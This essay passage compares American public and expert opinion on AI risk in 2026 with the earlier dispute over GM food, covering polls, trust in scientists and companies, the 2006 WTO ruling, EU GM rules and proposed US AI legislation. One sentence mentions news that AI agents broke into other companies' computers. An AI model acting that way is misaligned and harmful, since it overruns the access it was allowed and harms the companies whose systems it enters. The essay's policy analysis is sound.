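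In a 2021 paper, van Stekelenburg and other colleagues reported three experiments with more than 1,500 American adults who held false beliefs about GM food or climate change. Some participants first learned why a scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognise one, then read a news article that reported a consensus against their own view. For GM food, this corrected more false beliefs than the article alone did. For climate change, it didn't seem to help, perhaps because Americans' views on climate follow party lines much more closely than their views on GM food do.

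Other objections to GM food have little to do with safety. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans for a 2016 paper and found that 64 per cent opposed genetic modification. Most of them, 45 per cent of the whole sample, said it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. Some may have answered this way because they couldn't imagine a GM food without risks. But a message about safety won't persuade anyone who meant the answer literally, or anyone who objects to patents on seeds.

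AI seems to provoke less opposition of this kind. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. About 27 per cent agreed at least somewhat that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and about half disagreed. The GM question was worded differently, though, and people in 2025 could already use AI every day, whereas few shoppers had ever noticed a benefit from GM maize.

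Information about GM food can also backfire. In 2003 Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer reported an experiment with about 1,650 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. They gave some participants various kinds of material about GM food and others nothing. None of the material improved attitudes, and those who read it were less likely to choose GM products than those who read nothing. Scholderer and Frewer concluded that the material mainly reminded people of the opinions they already had.

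A labelling law may have done more than any of these messages. In 2016 Vermont briefly required labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont and elsewhere in the United States before and after the law took effect, and estimated that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19 per cent. Labels give no information about safety, but they let shoppers avoid the product, and perhaps people fear a food less when they can refuse it.

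### What Americans said about AI in autumn 2026

Pollsters repeatedly questioned Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a Politico poll conducted by Public First, a London firm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University and CBS News reported their own polls in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

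| Poll | Date (2026) | Adults questioned | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064, online | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277, online | AI companies' efforts to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not gone far enough |
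| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | National poll | Future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | National poll | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 63 per cent that newspapers reported from Politico's poll combines the top three answers, and it falls to 37 per cent without the people who chose "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of moderate risk, but only 26 per cent chose that answer and the other 37 per cent chose a higher level of risk. The poll also didn't attach a number to "moderate". An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might well call that moderate, so many members of the public may largely agree with the median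 researcher.

Quinnipiac's question sets a lower bar by using the word "concerned". A person can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks very unlikely, as many people are about plane crashes. Asking whether extinction is likely sets a higher bar. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Because the questions differ, the figures of 73, 63 and 27 per cent could all be true of the same population at the same time.

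Jain's poll also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6 per cent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction by AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. AI researchers likewise thought there was a real chance of catastrophe but seldom called it their main worry. Some voters presumably think they can do nothing about the risk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up the film *Terminator* and said he had no way to control what happens. He worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

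In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Malicious use was also the top concern in the London survey of AI researchers.

Polls suggest that Americans want more caution over AI, but whether most of them support a pause depends heavily on how the question describes it. Politico found 48 per cent in favour of pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent against and 22 per cent unsure. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, reported that just under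 two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. People may have been more willing to accept a pause when the question gave a reason for it and a condition for ending it.

Many of the same people expect AI to do some good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a panel recruited at random from the whole population, a better method than polling volunteers online. In the spring, 57 per cent expected a positive effect on medical research and 16 per cent a negative one. Privacy had the worst ratings of the 13 areas covered, with 6 per cent expecting a positive effect and 69 per cent a negative one.

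Americans worry more about AI than people in most other countries do. In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. In the typical country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 42 per cent were about equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at around 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. But Americans fear GM food less than people do in most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2020, including South Korea.

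### Whether the warnings changed people's minds

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents Politico's poll as evidence that Americans have come to believe AI leaders' warnings. The poll measured opinion only once, so it can't show that opinion changed, let alone why, even though Public First began interviewing five days after Coxon's post.

Earlier polls suggest that Coxon did not cause most of the fear. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten the future of humanity, almost the same as Politico's 63 per cent three years later. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction when YouGov polled them in July 2023. The polls' wording varies too much to rule out a rise in concern.

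Pollsters who repeated a question found little change. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 and again in September whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent said more harm, about the same as in March. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, with a margin of error of three points either way. If the August sample was about as large, the margin for the difference between the two polls is roughly four points, so the rise may be chance.

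The IPS Journal essay cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI then improved for two years but worsened again in 2026, most among young adults.

Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that AI has entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. It describes Chapman University's annual survey of fears, which 1,221 adults answered in April 2026. About 52 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third among their fears. But the survey had not asked specifically about AI before 2026, so nobody knows where these fears would have ranked in earlier years.

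Annenberg used a better method for detecting change, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Opinion can therefore move quickly on something specific and local while people's general view of AI stays about the same. Another wave of the same panel could show whether general views shifted after September, but it would be hard to say how much of any shift was due to Coxon, to Amodei or to the news that AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

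To measure a warning's effect, a researcher has to decide who receives it. Hoes and Gilardi did this in their experiments with headlines, but a longer, more personal argument might have a larger effect.

On 11 March 2026, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, measured how an argument about AI risk affected an audience at Harvard. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. The survey reused AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

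The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third of the participants raised their estimate, 7 per cent lowered it, and the rest gave the same answer twice. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
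| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits common sense, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from an hour of them. Participants also became more confident in their estimates, and the least informed gained the most confidence. An hour with one persuasive speaker may make newcomers more confident without making them better informed, although Kestin and Soares interpret the change as people updating their beliefs. The fall among the experts comes from two people out of ten, so we can conclude almost nothing from it.

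The study can't show how the public would respond, because its audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already very worried. It had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, so some of the rise may reflect politeness towards the speaker or guesses about what he hoped for. Anonymous voting reduces those effects but doesn't remove them. Half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and people who left early or ignored the second one may have been the least impressed. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and he runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that developers should not build superintelligence.

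Campaigners seeking to use a consensus message about AI have a harder task than defenders of GM food did, because they can't truthfully say that scientists agree a catastrophe is likely. They could say that most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed wanted more work on safety, but their opponents could reply that most of those in the London survey thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks. A layperson who heard both would probably conclude that the experts are split. In a 2020 review of experiments on how audiences respond to scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to weaken people's belief and trust. Giving a range or a margin of error usually did no harm.

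### Whom people trust

In a Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 3 per cent trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, 21 per cent trusted them somewhat, 29 per cent did not trust them much and 45 per cent did not trust them at all. The companies themselves are distrusted almost as much. Văn Hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động*, a Vietnamese news report on American opinion, cites a May 2026 poll in which 69 per cent distrusted developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

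Part of this distrust predates the current generation of AI. In the same poll, 69 per cent did not expect large technology companies to act in their customers' best interests, up from 58 per cent in 2019. Gallup found in the summer of 2026 that 41 per cent had little or no confidence in big technology companies, compared with 24 per cent in 2020. People who already distrusted companies such as Facebook have had little reason to trust AI companies more.

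People are also suspicious of AI companies' motives. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults. Large majorities thought the companies encourage people to use AI in order to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also want to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so most Americans seem to think their motives are mixed. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure people use AI appropriately.

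In October 2024, 76 per cent of Americans told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. For a report published in 2023, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland asked more than 17,000 people in 17 countries whom they trusted to develop and govern AI. At least three-quarters had some confidence in their country's universities and research institutions. Governments and commercial organisations came last, and about a third of people had little or no confidence in them.

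Pollsters have mostly asked about scientists in general or about companies and their leaders. Coxon and Hubinger, researchers paid by an AI company, fit neither category, and it is largely unknown whether the public sees such people as scientists or as company representatives. This matters a great deal for September's warnings, because people who see Hubinger as a scientist may take his 10 per cent figure as a finding, while those who see him as an Anthropic employee may take it as an advertisement.

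The ranking was the same in the GM dispute. In Pew's 2016 survey, 35 per cent of Americans trusted scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the health effects of GM food, compared with 7 per cent for food industry leaders. Yet trust in a group is a poor guide to whether people accept what it says. Many Americans who trusted scientists still rejected their assurances that GM food was safe, and many now share AI executives' alarm about AI without trusting the executives.

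Alarm may be easier to believe than reassurance. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported in 2001 that people had more confidence in studies that found a health risk than in studies that found none. If this holds outside the laboratory, it would help the campaigners in the GM dispute and the worried researchers in the AI dispute, whatever the evidence in either case. A more reasonable explanation is that people usually discount what a company says in its own favour, and a chief executive who calls his product dangerous doesn't appear to be doing that. But polls cannot distinguish either explanation from a simpler one, that people were already worried about AI and noticed when someone important agreed with them.

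People who respect science more seem to see more benefit in AI, but not much less risk. Eom and colleagues divided their respondents into three groups according to how far they trust science, defer to scientists in public decisions, and believe that science benefits society. In the group with the highest regard for science, 75 per cent supported AI research, compared with 50 per cent in the lowest. This gap is partly built into the grouping, because someone who thinks science benefits society will tend to support more of it. In the highest group, 48 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53 per cent in the lowest.

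### Experts and the public on AI's benefits

In surveys, AI researchers as a group are less gloomy about AI than the public is, so scientists and the public have not exchanged places since the GM dispute.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared their London survey of AI researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 57 per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 28 per cent thought the risks were greater. Among the researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Thirty-six per cent of the public said that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, though the team found no substantial difference between its British respondents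 and the rest.

Pew published a closer comparison in April 2025. It had put the same questions to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. When asked about themselves, 76 per cent of the experts expected to benefit from AI, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

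| Question | Experts | Public | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is safe to eat (Pew, 2014) | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 87% | 57% | 30 |

The gap is in the same direction in all three rows and in the survey by Bao and colleagues, which grouped AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 21 per cent of the scientists saw high benefits and low risks, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Sceptics, who saw low benefits and high risks, made up 10 per cent of the scientists and 25 per cent of the public.

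The public is more wary than experts of both GM food and AI, but its wariness of AI is not necessarily the same mistake. Evidence can largely settle whether approved GM food is safe to eat, so the public's disagreement with scientists about it was mostly an error. Whether AI will be good for a country depends partly on who gains from it and how much people mind losing their jobs or privacy. AI researchers are likely to gain, and they know it. Most of the AAAS members who called GM food safe had no connection with it, whereas the AI experts have built careers on the technology they were judging, and people who dislike AI seldom choose that career.

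People who use AI often are more optimistic about it than people who don't, but familiarity may not be the cause. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of people who had used AI many times in the past month expected it to have a positive effect on the country, and 29 per cent expected a negative one. Among people who hadn't used it, 9 per cent expected a positive effect and 54 per cent a negative one. People who expect harm from AI have a reason not to use it, so their opinions may shape their use instead of the other way round. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed.

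When researchers and the British public chose from the same list of possible harms from AI, both picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three. The public saw the dangers as well as the researchers did, but saw the benefits less clearly.

Expert and public views on catastrophe are harder to compare, because nobody seems to have asked experts and a representative sample of the public the same question at the same time. The available figures suggest that the public is at least as worried as the typical researcher. In AI Impacts' survey, about a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25 per cent or more, while Politico found that 37 per cent of Americans called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. The questions differ, and small changes of wording have large effects on answers about this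 subject, but the distortion would have to be very large if researchers were in fact alarmed and the public complacent.

Experts and the public agree most closely about AI companies and regulation. In Pew's surveys, 59 per cent of the public and 55 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities felt this way, but only 39 per cent of those at private companies. In both groups, most people were more worried that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far (58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts).

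## Who may decide when experts reassure or warn

Most AI experts and most Americans worry that the government will do too little to regulate AI, but they may still disagree about who should write the rules and how much risk to allow. Science could not settle those questions for GM crops either, and European governments were still arguing over them long after scientists had largely agreed about food safety.

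A decision is legitimate if it is rightful, either in the eyes of the people it binds or by a stated standard. People may accept a decision because whoever made it knew the facts, or because they had a say in it, often through representatives they can vote out. A decision can have one source of legitimacy without the other. A dictator with good toxicologists might set sensible limits on pesticides, and voters might choose a bridge design that engineers know will collapse. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf similarly distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from participation, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems.

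In Europe's dispute over GM crops, scientific assessments supported the regulators, while public opinion supported their opponents. In the American dispute over AI, worried experts and worried citizens mostly agree that more caution is needed, and their main opponent is an elected president.

### The trade ruling of 2006

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt on GM approvals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, partly to gain access to the European market. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also blamed the halt for decisions by developing countries to restrict GM imports and research. Europe replied that it had a right to allow GM products onto the market only after a careful assessment of their risks.

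The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets each government choose how much protection it wants. But a government that restricts a product must base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment. It may restrict a product without one only provisionally, while there is too little evidence for an assessment.

WTO panels normally take about six months. This one started work in March 2004, repeatedly postponed its report, and published it in September 2006 (Wüger, 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). It ruled that Europe had delayed its decisions on GM products without justification, and it ruled against the member states that had banned products the EU had approved. According to the WTO (2006), the panel found that none of these national bans rested on a proper risk assessment, so it could presume that they lacked sufficient scientific evidence. The governments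 could not argue that there was too little evidence to assess the products, because the EU's own scientific committees had already done so.

The ruling did not decide whether GM crops are safe. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the draft, lists this question among several that the panel expressly did not examine. Others include whether GM products are like conventional products and whether Europe may require approval before sale.

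Europe did not appeal, but the bans were slow to end. In March 2009 ministers from 22 of the 27 member states voted against making Austria and Hungary lift theirs. Canada settled its complaint that year and Argentina the next. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still lists the US dispute as pending.

Under the ruling, a government needed a scientific reason to refuse a crop, and voters' dislike of the crop was not enough. Ministers whose voters objected for non-scientific reasons had to present those objections as claims of risk, which their own scientists then rejected.

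### The questions citizens were asking

Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, who study how societies use science, argued that "the science says it is safe" answers a narrower question than the one citizens had asked. A 2001 study for the European Commission by Wynne, Claire Marris and others drew on 55 focus groups in five European countries. Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, why nobody had told them before the food was on sale, and whether regulators could control large companies. They rarely demanded proof of zero risk. Many remembered the official assurances about beef and mad cow disease, and did not expect officials to admit what they didn't know.

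In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Jasanoff proposed that people judge a new technology by asking what it is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. Toxicologists' feeding trials can help show who will be hurt and how anyone can know, but they have no bearing on what the technology is for or who benefits.

Wynne and Jasanoff took this argument to the WTO in a brief sent with three colleagues. They proposed that the panel give governments more discretion where scientists are uncertain and societies disagree about what matters. The panel accepted the brief but decided that taking it into account was unnecessary.

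American regulators also considered only scientific objections. When the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on a fast-growing GM salmon, it received about 38,000 and dismissed all but about 90 because they did not address the substance of its environmental analysis (Doezema 2019, *Why Science Can't Break the GMO Stalemate*). Environmental groups then sued, arguing among other things that the agency had ignored the harm to people who make their living from salmon fishing. Doezema thinks that if officials listen only to arguments about risk, people with other objections will express them as risks. This may explain some of the weak safety claims that campaigners made about GM food.

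In the summer of 2003 the British government asked the public about GM crops in a national debate with hundreds of local meetings. About 37,000 people returned feedback forms, and just over half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers suspected that such meetings attracted people with strong views, so they also convened 77 people chosen to resemble the wider population. This group was less hostile at first, and as its members learned more they saw more benefits for poor countries but also became more worried about the risks. In March 2004 the government nevertheless approved one GM maize in principle, saying there was no scientific case for a blanket ban. Bayer, which owned the maize, gave it up within weeks.

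### What it costs to ignore the science

Mark Lynas, a British journalist who once destroyed GM crops as an activist and now defends them, complains that opponents disguise moral objections as scientific ones. He would rather they said openly that they think it is wrong to put a bacterial gene into maize. Doezema reports that Lynas asked old friends from the environmental movement to comment on a draft of his book. One of them, the writer George Monbiot, told him that he accepted the consensus on safety but worried about corporate power. Lynas looked into this and found that fewer than 2 per cent of Paraguay's landowners hold 80 per cent of its farmland, most of it planted with Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans. He conceded that the politics of GM crops matter, but did not accept that they justify keeping the seeds from farmers who want them.

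In 2002, during a food shortage that threatened more than two million people, Zambia's government refused GM maize offered as aid. It cited fears about health and about losing exports to Europe. Aid agencies found other food, but hungry people bore the risk that none would be found. European consumers who rejected GM food could buy something else, and they had no vote in Zambia or duty to anyone there. A refusal can therefore be legitimate for the people who make it and still harm others who had no say.

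In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected that scholars like Wynne had shown convincingly why the public should take part in technical decisions but had not explained where that participation should stop. They proposed that people without relevant expertise, whether from training or experience, should have no special standing on technical questions, such as whether a protein causes allergies, but that everyone should have a say in what to do about the answers.

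Scientific and political questions are hard to separate in practice, because someone has to choose which hazards to study, and Wynne and Jasanoff are right that this choice isn't purely technical. But when a government claims that a food is poisonous, scientists can check the claim. A government that wants to refuse a crop to protect small farms can do so openly, if the law lets it give that reason.

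### Europe's compromise

A directive adopted in March 2015 lets each EU member state ban the growing of an approved GM crop on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, and keeping other products free of GM material. The EU had been deadlocked because member states rarely mustered a large enough majority to approve or reject a GM crop. The decision then fell to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which usually followed the advice of EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. The directive left the safety assessment with EFSA. A national ban must be proportionate and may not contradict EFSA's environmental assessment.

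By the autumn of 2015, 17 member states and four regions in two others had used the directive to keep out GM crops. Monsanto agreed to leave Latvia and Greece out of its application to grow GM maize, but complained that the two countries were ignoring science. The directive covers only cultivation. The Commission proposed extending it to imported GM food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75, partly because it would have restored barriers between member states and partly because livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans.

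The newest rules concern plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that existing GM law covered such plants. Food Ingredients First's *EU Parliament’s environmental committee backs trilogue deal on New Genomic Techniques* reports that negotiators agreed on lighter rules in December 2025 and that the committee backed them by 47 votes to 31, although consumer and organic groups warned of weaker safeguards. The full Parliament adopted them in June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promotes them as a way to get plants that can withstand pests and a changing climate.

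The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that the law sorts these plants into two categories:

| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Few, simple changes that could also arise in conventional breeding | More extensive or complex changes |
| Approval | Verification, then the same treatment as conventional plants | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
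| Labels | Seed bags, plus a public database | Full labelling and traceability |
| National bans on growing | No special right to ban | Allowed |

This follows the principle of the 1987 National Academy of Sciences white paper, that regulators should judge the plant and not the method. Parliament insisted on one exception. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes an insecticide cannot be NGT-1, even if its genetic change is tiny and could have happened in nature. Since this rule applies however the plant got the trait, it makes more sense as a judgement about how farmers would use it. The American committee's findings on resistant weeds offer some support for that judgement.

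Europe has therefore taken back part of what it conceded in 2015. Labels won't show that bread contains NGT-1 wheat, and member states will lose their special right to ban it. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, so not before the summer of 2028.

### What a warning adds and what it leaves open

A scientific warning about AI removes a government's best excuse for inaction. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, saying that the panel's report is the moment the world "stops being able to say it didn't know". A warning also helps justify fairly cheap measures, such as outside testing and a duty to report accidents, which would be sensible even if the chance of catastrophe were small. And when the people building a system admit they may lose control of it, others can reasonably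 ask what entitles them to continue.

Knowing that a risk exists doesn't give anyone authority over how much of it other people must bear. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. Even when someone is right about what should happen, others can reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Two people may both believe Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction and still want different laws, because one hopes AI will cure her illness and the other has three young children. When the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in November 2026, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic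 midterm sweep*. Expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to tell him that he is wrong to want the research to continue.

The argument applies to the companies as much as to their critics. If Hubinger's 10 per cent risk estimate doesn't entitle him to shut the industry down, it doesn't entitle Anthropic to expose everyone to that risk either. In the GM dispute, Monsanto could at least say it did not believe its product would hurt anyone.

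Europe's 2015 compromise would not work for catastrophic AI risk. Austria can keep GM maize out of its fields and largely avoid the effects it dislikes, but a country that banned superintelligence would still share the fate of countries that built it. Everyone therefore has a stake in the decision, though few people have any control over it. The National reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has warned that governments and ordinary people will lose influence over what happens if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules (UN News, 2026).

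### Companies that ask for rules

Developers know the most about their own systems, so governments need their help to write rules. This gives developers influence even if they are honest. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and a slower pace overall.

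UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes some of the proposed rules. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of one that is too dangerous. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human intelligence.

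The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams exaggerated somewhat in reporting this as a halt to the development of its most advanced models.

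Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He objects that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. LeCun and Sacks had already made the first objection, the charge of regulatory capture. The second deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a regulator who can block any model has great power and voters will struggle to judge how well she uses it.

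Self-imposed limits have a different weakness, because the company judges its own compliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes that the company really did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the public can't check the dates. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic. They may be able to check, but citizens can't appoint or dismiss them.

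Companies also sought to influence the rules on GM food. In 2001 the New York Times reported that Monsanto executives had visited Vice-President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal regulation, which they hoped would reassure the public. In both cases the rules could benefit the company and everyone else. Amodei's proposals for outside testing and incident reports would make the public less dependent on what Anthropic chooses to reveal. But Congress would have little besides the companies' advice to go on when it set the length of the waiting period. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a law that would broadly override the states' own AI rules, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to escape regulation.

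### What the American government did

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules, and then require companies to get federal approval before deploying such systems. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

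MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of a company. A board of AI experts would advise the new department. The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower threshold than the usual one, which requires far exceeding human performance, and officials would have great latitude in deciding which systems meet it.

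President Trump resisted calls for more government oversight and preferred a promise from the companies. On 29 September he and the heads of six of them signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, and Trump said the companies would "self-police". In the WTO dispute in 2003, the American government held that Europe needed scientific evidence to restrict a technology. Its view of what science requires had changed by 2026, when it left the restrictions to the industry despite expert warnings.

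Trump had won an election, so his refusal had some democratic legitimacy, but that legitimacy weakened in November when Democrats won both houses of Congress (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). From January 2027, the new majority can hold hearings and demand documents. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours (National Law Review, 2026, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.

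Observers disagree about whether this will produce a law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. The National Law Review's lawyers see a real chance of gridlock. By Hashim's early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Trump hasn't softened his position so far. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

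It is also unclear what voters authorised. MeriTalk cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim concludes that, apart from some local contests, AI did not decide the result. Voters were clearest about data centres, which they chose to restrict or ban in 46 of 47 local measures, according to The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy*. This Hong Kong editorial reads the votes as part of a mandate for tougher oversight of the whole technology sector. But Tom's Hardware attributes the opposition largely to electricity bills and noise, so a vote against a data centre need not reflect any view on whether AI could cause extinction.

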